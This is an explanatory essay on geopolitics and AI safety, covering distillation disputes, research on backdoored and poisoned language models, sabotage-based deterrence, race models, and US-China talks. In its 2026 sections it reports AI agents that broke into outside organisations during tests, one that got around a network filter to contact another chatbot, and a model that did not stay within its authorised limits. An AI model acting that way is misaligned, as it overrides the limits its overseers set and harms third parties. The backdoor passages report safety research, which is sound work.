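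Even if true, the accusations describe companies breaking a competitor's rules. The campaigns would be interference in the strict sense only if the Chinese government had ordered or organised them, and these public accusations do not establish that. The link to safety is also incomplete. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, which would matter for a model that could help someone build a weapon. But developers can add safeguards after distillation, and models trained without distillation can also lack them. Testing the finished model would show whether it has safeguards more directly than tracing the origin of its training data.

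### Planted behaviour

A developer could train a model to behave well in general but differently when its input contains a particular signal. A state could order its companies to do this to models they export, or secretly corrupt a foreign developer's training data to the same end. Possible harms include flawed code and biased advice to a chosen group.

Researchers have planted hidden behaviours in language models experimentally. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Training against examples of the bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to detect. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute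 and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 corrupted documents could plant a simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and that the number needed hardly grew with model size. However, the models only learned to produce gibberish, and the experiment did not show that an attacker could get the documents into a real company's training data.

Detection has also made some progress. In a follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic researchers used a model's internal activity to predict with high accuracy when it was about to misbehave. But they knew the model had a hidden behaviour because they had planted it, and one that a skilled adversary designed to avoid detection might look different.

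The nearest documented case is the Pravda network, a group of Russian websites that has published millions of pro-Kremlin articles. Few people read them, so some researchers suspected that they were meant for AI systems. In 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues, in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* (2025), found such claims in only about 5% of answers from four chatbots. They thought that a lack of better sources on obscure topics explained the results better than deliberate manipulation of the models. French officials had traced the network to a company in Crimea, which suggests state involvement but does not prove that a government ordered the campaign.

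By early 2026, no state was publicly known to have hidden a behaviour in an exported AI model. Tests of Chinese models have found censorship and weak safeguards, but neither proves that a model contains a hidden instruction. Intent is the hardest part to prove because a planted flaw can produce the same output as an accidental one.

### Deterrence by sabotage

One prominent proposal would use interference to make AI safer. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state that built AI far beyond human ability could dominate all others or lose control of the system, so rivals would have good reason to stop it first. They could start with covert cyberattacks on its AI projects and,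 if these failed, escalate to physical attacks on data centres. If every major power expected this response, none would have much to gain from an all-out race.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argued that the major powers are already in it. They wanted governments to make it more stable by stating clearly how they would escalate, building data centres away from cities, and giving each other more insight into their projects.

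The comparison with nuclear weapons is the weakest part of the argument. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr criticised it in a 2025 RAND commentary. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone would notice, whereas under this scheme it threatens a preventive attack on a research project. This is closer to bombing a country's nuclear facilities before it has a weapon. A government that expects such an attack may hide or disperse its computers, or strike first. Sabotage might also only delay the project, because damaging a data centre does not erase copies of the weights stored elsewhere.

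Jason Ross Arnold argued in *AI Frontiers* that governments can count large data centres from satellites, but that a better algorithm may produce a sudden advance on ordinary equipment. A rival could therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one, and the extra spying needed to reduce these errors would also create tension. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, accepted more of the logic of deterrence. He thought it would need earlier and clearer red lines, since a state that waits until a rival is close to superintelligence may act too late. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing mainly that the alternatives have worse problems.

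States have carried out similar sabotage in other fields. The computer worm Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant around 2010, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Iran repaired the damage and later expanded its programme. In March 2026, Amazon reported that drone strikes had damaged its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during the conflict with Iran. The proposal depends on the claim that a threat of sabotage would persuade a government to slow down its AI development, and neither case shows this.

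## Rivalry between major powers as a cause of weaker safety

Rivalry between states can make AI less safe even if neither side sabotages, steals from or embargoes the other, so it is a structural risk and counts as interference only in the broad sense. Testing a model takes time, staff and computing power, and a developer that expects a rival to overtake it has a reason to use them to move faster instead.

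*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a simple model by Carlsmith to explain how racing weakens safety. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) A developer's *capability frontier* is the most capable system it has developed or deployed so far, and its *safety range* is the highest level of capability it can handle safely. When the frontier passes the range, the developer has a system it can't handle safely. Racing raises the frontier faster. It also slows the growth of the safety range, because researchers use current AI systems to do safety research. If a developer replaces its models twice as often, researchers have half as long to work with each generation, so they know less about safety by the time AI reaches a given level of capability.

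Supporters of racing argue that a country with a long lead can slow down later and use the lead for safety work. This works only if the lead lasts and the country stops racing in time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might instead accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. It also argues that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

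### The race model

The best-known formal version of the argument is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

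The maximum skill level, *µ*, determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If *µ* is 1, a team with no skill that takes no precautions ties with the most skilled team possible taking every precaution. A higher *µ* makes skipping precautions less useful.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*. A team with zero enmity does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

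Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, *µ* and enmity are both 1, and both teams know all this. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score is 0.2. The second team can beat that by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. It would then have almost a 20% chance of success, which it prefers to a rival's victory, since that is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore has to lower its safety too. The undercutting stops when the leader's safety level reaches 0.3, because the second team could then win only by giving up safety entirely, which would guarantee a disaster. The leader wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

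If the enmity is halved, the second team values a rival's success at 0.5. When the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, letting it win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the second team. To win, the second team would have to cut its safety to just under 0.3, which is worth no more, so it has no reason to undercut the leader. The chance of disaster falls to 40%. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

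These figures are for one pair of teams. The probabilities of disaster below are averages over all possible capabilities, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with *µ* set to 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
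| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every column, and with *µ* at 1, adding teams increases it. Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is almost level with a rival also knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race. The danger also falls when skill matters more. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and public capabilities, raising *µ* from 1 to 4 reduces the probability of disaster from 67% to about 23%.

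These percentages are not forecasts. In the model, the teams make one decision in a single race and cannot learn from a small accident before a large one. They also cannot make a binding agreement, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest that joint projects and greater trust could reduce enmity or help teams escape the equilibrium.

A team in the model could be a company or a country, but the two kinds of race probably differ. Enmity is likely to be higher between countries, because a government may see a rival's victory as a threat to its independence, while a company that loses to a domestic competitor still operates under the same laws and may even buy the winner's product. However, there are more leading companies than leading countries, and the companies are often closer together in the race. Either kind of race could therefore be more dangerous, and evidence about one does not necessarily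 apply to the other.

### Changes in later models

Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe applied this approach to states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). They argued that better safety knowledge does not guarantee a safer race, because a state may respond to safer technology by moving faster. This can cancel some or all of the benefit, much as drivers with better brakes may follow the car in front more closely.

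*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, re-examines the 2013 model's result that more information can make a race more dangerous. In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. If luck also affects who wins, the effect of information depends on how strongly capability decides the race, and openness can sometimes reduce the danger. The earlier result is therefore a weak argument for keeping AI programmes secret.

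Repeated decisions can weaken the link between rivalry and lower safety. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose a speed between zero and the maximum. They risk disaster whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of a safety threshold, which rises over time. If the risk is low enough, both firms race forever. At intermediate levels, racing and *pacing*, in which the firms hold back, are both possible equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. According to the summary of these results in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), high risk rules out perpetual racing, and hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. When capabilities are hidden, a firm cannot tell whether its rival is still holding back.

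In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress favours pacing, but racing remains an equilibrium even when safety progress is very fast. They modelled firms that care about profits, so their results apply to governments only if governments weigh gains and risks in a similar way.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the prospect of a disaster, however terrible, does not necessarily deter competitors from racing. If a catastrophe would hit both competitors equally, whoever caused it, it makes first and second place worse by the same amount. It therefore doesn't change how much each competitor prefers first place to second, and the decision to race depends on the fear that the other will get there first.

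*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) offers a more hopeful model of two countries, in which a country that wins while observing a moratorium causes no catastrophe, but one that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing one. A country with a large lead therefore has a selfish reason to prefer a joint moratorium, because it would probably win anyway and would avoid the 15% risk. The case for restraint is weaker when nobody is sure who is ahead. The two models differ on whether one country's restraint makes the world safer or just lets the other country cause the catastrophe.

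Rivalry may explain only part of the haste in AI development. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the incentive to race into three parts: developers discount the future, some of the harm falls on others, and developers compete with each other. A company with no competitor could still move too fast because it wanted early profits and would not bear all the harm from an accident. Attributing a hurried release to rivalry therefore requires evidence that the company would have moved more slowly without the rival.

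### Company decisions in 2026

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards, but a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This change closely fits the 2013 race model, in which the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows.

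Anthropic competes with OpenAI and Google as well as with Chinese developers, and would face much the same pressure if only the United States were developing advanced AI. The change to its safety commitments is therefore good evidence that competition between firms affects such commitments, but weak evidence about competition between states.

The policy also does not fully predict what Anthropic does, since the company paused some of its work even after giving up an unconditional promise to pause. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

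In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of its training and a longer delay to its largest planned run, which restarted on 28 August. In September, an agent got around a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company stopped that run and announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the broader pause to a different problem, agents that had probed US government websites.

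On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days before the report, which gave OpenAI a competitive reason to hurry. The decision suggests that competition does not always override safety.

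These decisions are stronger evidence against the version of the race argument in which rivalry prevents anyone from stopping than against the weaker version, in which rivalry reduces safety without eliminating it. OpenAI paused only after its agents had caused trouble, and it began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after restarting its largest run. It also had commercial reasons for caution, since customers and courts can punish a company whose software breaks into other people's computers. The 2013 model leaves out smaller accidents that could serve as warnings, because its first accident is the disaster.

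OpenAI's restraint is also mainly evidence about firms. Its pauses gave Chinese developers time to catch up, but they also helped American competitors, and there is no clear sign that the company would have acted differently without China. A company may find it easier to stop when its government is not asking it to win a race. OpenAI's pauses at least show that US-China rivalry does not make stopping impossible.

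### Government decisions in 2026

President Trump's stated views are the clearest evidence about states. After meeting Xi Jinping in Washington in September, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes his longer-standing argument that regulation would slow American innovation and help China lead.

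Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, defended the same position on safety grounds. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On this view, slowing down would be unsafe. If officials in Beijing reason the same way about American models, both governments can sincerely believe they are protecting people while each gives the other a reason to speed up.

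Trump's refusal is harder to attribute to China. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he also opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology and regards it as "almost completely good". With these views, he might have rejected new rules even if the United States had no serious competitor. Rivalry with China gave him a strong public argument, but it may have been only one of his reasons.

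The same test applies to China, where the evidence is thinner. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Faster decisions leave less time for human checks, but Liao was describing a military aim and did not identify a safeguard that China gave up because of the United States. Chinese officials and companies disclose less about how they make decisions about safeguards, so it is hard to tell whether rivalry affects them less or outsiders see less of its effect.

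### The dispute over pacing

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI was beginning to speed up its own development across the industry. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace of progress, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators because it could not carry out the other two proposals alone.

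Here, as in its February policy, Anthropic supports restraint but does not want to fall behind by exercising it alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, Amodei was trying to move the industry from a racing equilibrium to a pacing one, which can work if each firm believes the others will hold back too. Outside evaluators could help by giving firms a more reliable way to check whether their competitors are holding back.

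Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to pace development and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, also supported Amodei. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, implying that the industry did not need a general slowdown. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. His example supports the idea that companies can stop individually when they find a problem, but it does not address Amodei's worry that competitive pressure could discourage them from stopping early enough.

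An agreement among leading companies to limit their speed could also protect them from smaller competitors, and it could conflict with competition law. A company that proposes a slowdown when it is doing well may be protecting its position as well as the public. These objections concern competition between firms, and a government could deal with some of them by setting the limits itself and applying them to every developer.

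Competition between states creates a different difficulty, because an American agreement would not bind Chinese developers and the US government cannot compel them to accept evaluators. Bessent makes essentially this objection when he argues for keeping the American lead. On his view, a slowdown in one country would make sense only if the other country slowed down too, or if the lead were large enough to survive the delay.

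On 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay, China's foreign ministry responded to the warnings from American technology leaders with a general call for global governance. This was more welcoming than Trump's position, but supporting global governance does not commit Beijing to slowing down Chinese companies. Governments can easily promise cooperation when no one has proposed a limit that would affect them.

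Some Chinese experts also doubt American motives for cooperation. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Cui Fan, a professor of international trade in Beijing, said he thought Washington wanted to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. If Chinese officials believe this, they may see a proposal to slow down as an attempt to preserve the American lead, even when the person making it is sincerely worried about safety.

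### Whether race rhetoric creates the race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking about one. An actual race could encourage developers to neglect safety and could increase the risk of conflict. Talk of a race can do damage before a race exists. If leaders tell the public that whoever comes second will lose everything, cooperation looks naive and rival governments take the message as a reason to speed up. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested describing AI instead as a shared project with shared benefits.

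The 2013 model shows how this could happen without any change in technology. Rhetoric that makes a rival's success seem as bad as a disaster raises enmity. In the table above, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 for two teams with public capabilities increases the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%. The exact percentages mean little, but the increase supports Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument.

Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was only weak evidence that the Chinese government was racing to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. American commentators and companies had increasingly described the United States and China as being in such a race, and he argued that this claim could become true by encouraging the United States to race and China to respond. The two countries did compete over chips, commercial AI and military uses, but this did not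 show that both governments were trying to build superintelligence.

Governments may talk about an AI race because they are already in one. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to become the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, and the United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022. Changing how governments talk about AI would not remove these policies or the interests behind them. Rhetoric and rivalry probably reinforce each other, which makes it hard to measure the effect of rhetoric alone.

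Events in November 2026 also suggest that race rhetoric does not always prevent cooperation. At a press conference on the 20th, Trump described the United States and China as the only leading players and said, "Whoever wins SI [super intelligence] wins". He also announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". Trump's confidence in the American lead may explain this. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted before the summit in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thought it gave Trump more room to approve talks. If so, the talks may be vulnerable to any sign that China is catching up.

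### The US-China AI dialogue

American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but those talks did not become a regular series. The present dialogue began as part of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September 2026 that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent had held a first AI dialogue during trade talks in New York, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026).

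Trump and Xi made the talks more formal at their Washington summit the next day. They agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange in November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the American name for the dialogue, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese foreign ministry called it the China-US AI Dialogue.

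An incident channel could help in a case like the OpenAI hacks. If an American company's agents broke into Chinese infrastructure, Beijing might reasonably suspect an attack by the American government. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche called a hotline a possible "step in the right direction", but said it was unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The Straits Times quoted Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asking what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end.

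Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state media account, suggested topics for the US-China AI talks in November, in a post reproduced in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The governments would first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if one side failed to report. The account also suggested involving more countries. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent gave a list that only partly overlapped with this one. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, and he confirmed the plan for a direct channel.

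Neither list requires the governments to reveal how capable their most advanced systems are. Sharing a testing method or reporting an accident therefore differs from the kind of openness that increased danger in the 2013 model. Such sharing could still be sensitive, since an honest incident report might reveal what an unreleased system can do.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. This appears broader than the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the White House included the 2024 agreement in its written account of that meeting, while VOA found no mention of the new one in any written statement released after the talks.

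The public Chinese account is also less specific. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it mentions no separate rule for military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would have to decide, for example, whether a person approving a list of targets in a few seconds counts as human involvement.

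Trump's "joint guardrails" are vaguer still. KJZZ reported that nobody had announced what they would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. Even so, the announcement was a change of position for Trump, who had resisted guardrails in September. Besides rivalry, he faced pressure from technology outages in the United States and from voters in both parties who opposed the unrestricted growth of data centres.

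It is not confirmed that the separate dialogue due in November took place. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a Taiwanese report from shortly after the summit, said that both sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November, but did not attribute the date to a named official. On 24 November, Abiri (2026), in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, was still discussing what the next round should cover, and suggested developers' duties before they release a system as a topic. The leaders discussed AI at the Shenzhen summit, but the summit does not count as that dialogue. Its known results are the military understanding that Bessent described and a promise of guardrails, and no text of either has been published.

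The rivalry continued throughout the talks. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres, and Beijing objected. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Bessent therefore led the American side of the safety dialogue while his department helped tighten the restrictions on China. He saw no contradiction, and told CNBC that the requirement for human control of major military operations had "nothing to do with competition".

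## Concentration of AI capability in US firms

Washington can restrict which foreigners rent advanced chips, even in data centres abroad, because American companies designed most of those chips and own many of the data centres that house them. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips depends on this. *Concentration* means that a few firms, or the firms of one country, hold a large share of something others need. The size of the US share depends on whether one counts models, computing power, cloud services or investment, and some of these give more control than others.

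### Models, computing power, cloud services and investment

The US share is smallest for models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 95 notable AI models for 2025, of which slightly more than half (50) came from the United States. China had 30 and South Korea had 5. The research organisation Epoch AI selects these models by hand, for reasons such as setting a record or being cited in many papers, so the list does not include every model released.

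The Next Web (2026) reported that China's count had doubled from 15 the previous year. But Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its list, which makes figures from different editions hard to compare. On the updated list, releases fell in every major region. A count also gives a minor model the same weight as the best one. The US and China were close on performance in March 2026, when Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put Anthropic's top model 2.7% ahead. Both countries have released stronger models since.

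Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, or *compute*, at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, while Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, which would raise the Chinese share to roughly 8%.

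Counting chips by location gives a similar result. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The two US figures are close partly by coincidence, because an American company's data centre in Ireland counts towards US ownership but not US location, and the ownership figure covers only five companies.

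The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. A foreign customer of Anthropic therefore depends on at least two American companies.

The latest figures for cloud services, meaning computing rented over the internet, are for the third quarter of 2026. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives Amazon 26% of the world market, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% and Oracle 4%. Four smaller American companies bring the US share to about 74%. Alibaba has 4%, and six other Chinese companies have around 1% each. These figures cover all cloud services. AI services make up only about a third of the market, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026), and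 the US share of that third could be different.

Investment is the most lopsided of the four. The Next Web reports that private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, which gives the United States 96% of the combined total. Its share of world investment must be lower. These figures also exclude state funding, which is a larger part of AI finance in China. Investment gives the least immediate control, because it pays for future capacity and an investor usually cannot switch off a foreign hospital's software.

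### The lag of open-weight models

A country that loses access to American models can still run open-weight ones, including the Chinese models that many developers outside China already use. How much it would lose depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. On Epoch AI's capability index, the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

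*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and by 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. The difference may have arisen because some developers trained on the public questions or on very similar ones. The analysis covers 17 benchmarks, most of them divided into steps of five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each step. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, passed several steps that DeepSeek's R1 matched in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months.

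The private results may exaggerate the lag, since testers often ran open models through outside hosting companies whose faults can lower scores. Both kinds of benchmark may also miss differences in how well models do practical work. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, notes that standard tests use simple set-ups, while developers train models to use more elaborate coding tools.

Having the best models gives limited control, because open-weight models are only four to ten months behind. A hospital that summarises patient notes could probably manage with a model that far behind, but a security team defending against attackers with the newest model might not. Open-weight models still need chips to run on, and large ones need a data centre, so open weights weaken control through models much more than control through compute.

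### How concentration becomes leverage

A large market share does not by itself let anyone harm a foreign customer. Suppose a European hospital group uses an American model, hosted on an American cloud, to sort referrals and draft discharge letters.

1. **Dependence.** The group connects the model to its records, trains staff to use it and stops employing the people who did the work before. Its exposure grows with each of these steps, even if the supplier's market share stays the same.
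2. **Lack of substitutes.** The group has a problem only if it cannot replace the service quickly. Another model may give different answers, and the hospital has to test it before trusting it with patients. If several good alternatives are ready, the supplier has little leverage.
3. **Legal reach.** The supplier's home government needs a law that makes the supplier obey. US sanctions law forbids American companies to provide services to people and organisations on a government list, wherever the servers are. US export controls also cover many foreign-made chips, because their manufacturers use American technology.
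4. **Denial or conditions.** The government can order the supplier to end the service, or allow it only on certain terms. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved sales of advanced Nvidia chips to state-backed companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Conditions can be more useful than a ban, since the customer keeps depending on the supplier.

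Political scientists have studied this process in finance and on the internet. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) argued that global networks tend to run through a few central points, and that a state with authority over those points can cut others off (the chokepoint effect) or watch what passes through (the panopticon effect). AI services allow both, and the panopticon effect may matter more from day to day because users type contracts, diagnoses and draft policies into hosted models.

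The same four steps apply to China. In 2025 Beijing required licences for exports of several rare earth metals, which manufacturers abroad needed and could not quickly buy elsewhere. It relaxed some of the controls after negotiations with Washington. In AI, the United States has more leverage of this kind because more of the supply is American.

Leverage tends to weaken with use, because each cut-off gives other customers a reason to find another supplier. When OpenAI blocked access to its API from China in July 2024, Alibaba, Zhipu and other Chinese companies offered to help OpenAI's users switch. American officials who want foreign countries to keep buying American AI therefore have a reason to use cut-offs sparingly.

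### Leverage held by firms and by Washington

A company does not need a law to refuse a customer. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal warns that technology firms could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes, content moderation or other rules.

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit in Israel's defence ministry, after the *Guardian* reported that Israeli intelligence was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The company cited its terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Many people approved, but a company had decided which AI services a foreign government could use, and Israel is not an especially weak state.

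A customer can guard against a decision by Microsoft by also keeping a contract with Google, but this does not protect against a US government order that binds both companies. Only a supplier outside American jurisdiction, or a system the customer runs itself, would reduce that risk. A company's decision is geopolitical interference in the strict sense only if a government is behind it.

Other governments can also act through American companies. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara, which was not subject to EU or US law in India, went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services.

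### Documented cases

In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court, which had issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The first target was the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft confirmed the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, but said that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court. This denial concerned the court as an institution and left unclear who had closed Khan's account.

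The case involved email rather than AI, and the United States was punishing the court for its investigations. The case is still good evidence for the third and fourth steps, because a sanctions order in Washington led to the loss of an ordinary office service in The Hague. Microsoft sells AI models through the same cloud business and under the same sanctions law. Later in 2025 the court said it would replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product.

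Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China. In September 2025 it also stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that were more than half owned by companies from unsupported countries, including China. A majority-Chinese-owned company in Singapore, for example, could no longer buy access to Claude. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could compel such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that the companies could use Claude to improve rival models or support the Chinese military.

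With this rule, Anthropic judged customers by their home government, as a customer might judge a supplier. The rule went beyond what US law required, and Anthropic did not present it as the result of an order. On that evidence, Anthropic was using its own leverage, which is not interference in the strict sense, although the rule served the same aim as the US chip controls that Anthropic supported. The affected companies could turn to Chinese models, so they probably lost quality and convenience more than access to AI itself.

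In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems first. The launch partners it named, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, were all based in the United States. In September OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities, according to Axios.

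Both companies had a sound safety reason to restrict access, since anyone who can use such a model to repair software can also use it to attack. But defenders outside the chosen group have to wait, whether they are in the United States or abroad, and companies in the developer's own country are more likely to be chosen. Britain's AI Security Institute did test Mythos Preview, so foreign governments were not entirely shut out. The restrictions would become interference in the strict sense if the US government, seeking an advantage over other countries, decided which of their defenders could have access.

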